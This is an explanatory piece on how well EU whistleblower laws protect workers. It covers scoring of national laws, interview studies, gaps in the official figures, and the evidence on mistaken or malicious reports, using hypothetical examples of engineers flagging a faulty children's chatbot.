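The Government Accountability Project's *New Report Finds EU's Whistleblower Protections Universal but Uneven* (2026) announced the results of a separate study, which scored the laws of all 27 EU countries against 20 standards. The average score was 14.2 out of 20. The laws did best on who is covered and what employers may not do. They were much weaker on compensating workers for all their losses, where half failed the standard, and on temporary help while a case continues, where 44% failed.

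Temporary help during a case matters because compensation can come years after the dismissal. Suppose a court awards an engineer €80,000 three years after an unlawful dismissal. By then the engineer may have sold a flat, spent €30,000 on lawyers and taken a worse job. The law has worked in the sense that the engineer won, but a colleague who saw what happened might still decide to keep quiet.

Interviews give some idea of what happens before a case reaches court. Researchers from the VoiceGuard project spoke to 16 whistleblowers and 32 professionals, including lawyers, judges and psychologists, in six EU countries. They concluded in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Needs Analysis Report* that internal channels often create a false sense of compliance while reports disappear into a "black hole". Retaliation commonly took subtle forms, such as isolation or rumours, which are harder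 to prove than a dismissal.

Whistleblowers in Luxembourg reported much better experiences than those in the other five countries. According to Nowers, 80% of respondents there felt their report was handled professionally, and 60% felt protected from retaliation, compared with 12.5% in the other countries. This might show that good protection is possible under the same directive. But the whole project included only 16 whistleblowers, so the percentages can represent only a handful of people and are weak evidence that Luxembourg's approach works.

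These studies also rely heavily on campaigners and on people who had a bad experience. Someone whose manager thanked them and fixed the problem has little reason to contact a whistleblower organisation. The findings about the laws' content are more reliable, because anyone can check them and the European Commission had already found many of the same defects.

### What the figures leave out

The most important missing figure is the number of warnings employees never make. In 2020 the French health alert commission (CNDASPE) surveyed 34 public research and expert bodies that had to keep a register of health and environmental alerts. Only 13 kept one, and ten of those had never recorded a report. CNDASPE questioned whether staff knew they could make one. It seems unlikely that nothing had gone wrong at any of the ten.

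The Défenseur des droits says that an absence of internal reports does not prove an organisation is healthy, though some managers have told it otherwise. Every organisation has problems, and a healthy one finds out about them. Few of the public bodies that count internal reports separately receive more than ten a year.

Official statistics also miss problems that people fix informally. Suppose an engineer notices that a children's chatbot gives dangerous advice about fasting and tells a colleague, and the team corrects it before release. Nobody files a report or faces retaliation, and no child is harmed. This is the best outcome of a warning about a product, and it may also be the most common.

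A rise in reports is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that companies are behaving worse, that workers trust the system more, or that more people have heard of it. Reports to France's anti-corruption agency grew by 180% in a year. The increase followed a change in the law, and corruption is unlikely to have nearly tripled that quickly, so greater awareness and trust are more likely explanations. But greater trust is only part of the explanation if most of the new reports come from people who have misunderstood what the agency does.

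Better data would not be especially hard to collect. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* criticises governments for failing to gather and publish information on cases and their outcomes. Two years after each report, an authority could ask the person who made it whether they still had the same job, and compare the answers with those of similar workers. It could also record whether the product had changed. To find people who stayed silent, researchers would need to use anonymous surveys, asking first whether someone had seen a serious danger at work and only then whether they had told anyone.

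### Are many reports mistaken or malicious?

The available evidence suggests that malicious reports are rare, although employers sometimes fear that strong protection will encourage false accusations. People who handle internal reports told the Défenseur des droits that workers very seldom act in bad faith, and one experienced lawyer remembered only two completely baseless reports in a long career. This evidence is testimony rather than a systematic count, and a lawyer may never see the weakest reports. Still, at least some of these people would probably have noticed if deliberately false reports were common.

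Mistaken and misdirected reports are much more common, as figures from the French anti-corruption agency show, and sorting them takes up officials' time. Anonymous reports are especially difficult to handle when officials have no way to ask the sender questions, although they made up only 4–5% of the reports French authorities received in 2024 and 2025.

A warning can be true even if the person raising it has a personal grudge. At least a third of the whistleblowers studied by Beri and Baker had one, while at least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, so some had both. An engineer who dislikes a manager may look harder for faults in that manager's product, and those faults may be real. This supports the directive's rule that motive is irrelevant. It also means that whoever receives the report should examine the test results before the engineer's character.

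The harm from a mistaken report depends on who receives it. If an engineer wrongly tells the company that its chatbot is dangerous, the team may lose two days repeating the tests. If the engineer tells a newspaper, the company may lose customers who never hear about the correction. It therefore makes sense for the law to set stricter conditions for going to the press than for telling an employer or an authority.

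Beri and Baker add that false reports weaken respect for the law only if they succeed too often, because a company that expects punishment whatever it does has little reason to behave well. On this view, authorities should respond to false reports by checking them competently, which takes people who understand the product. If an authority's workload doubles while its staff stays the same, it is more likely both to pursue companies that have done nothing wrong and to drop cases against dangerous products.
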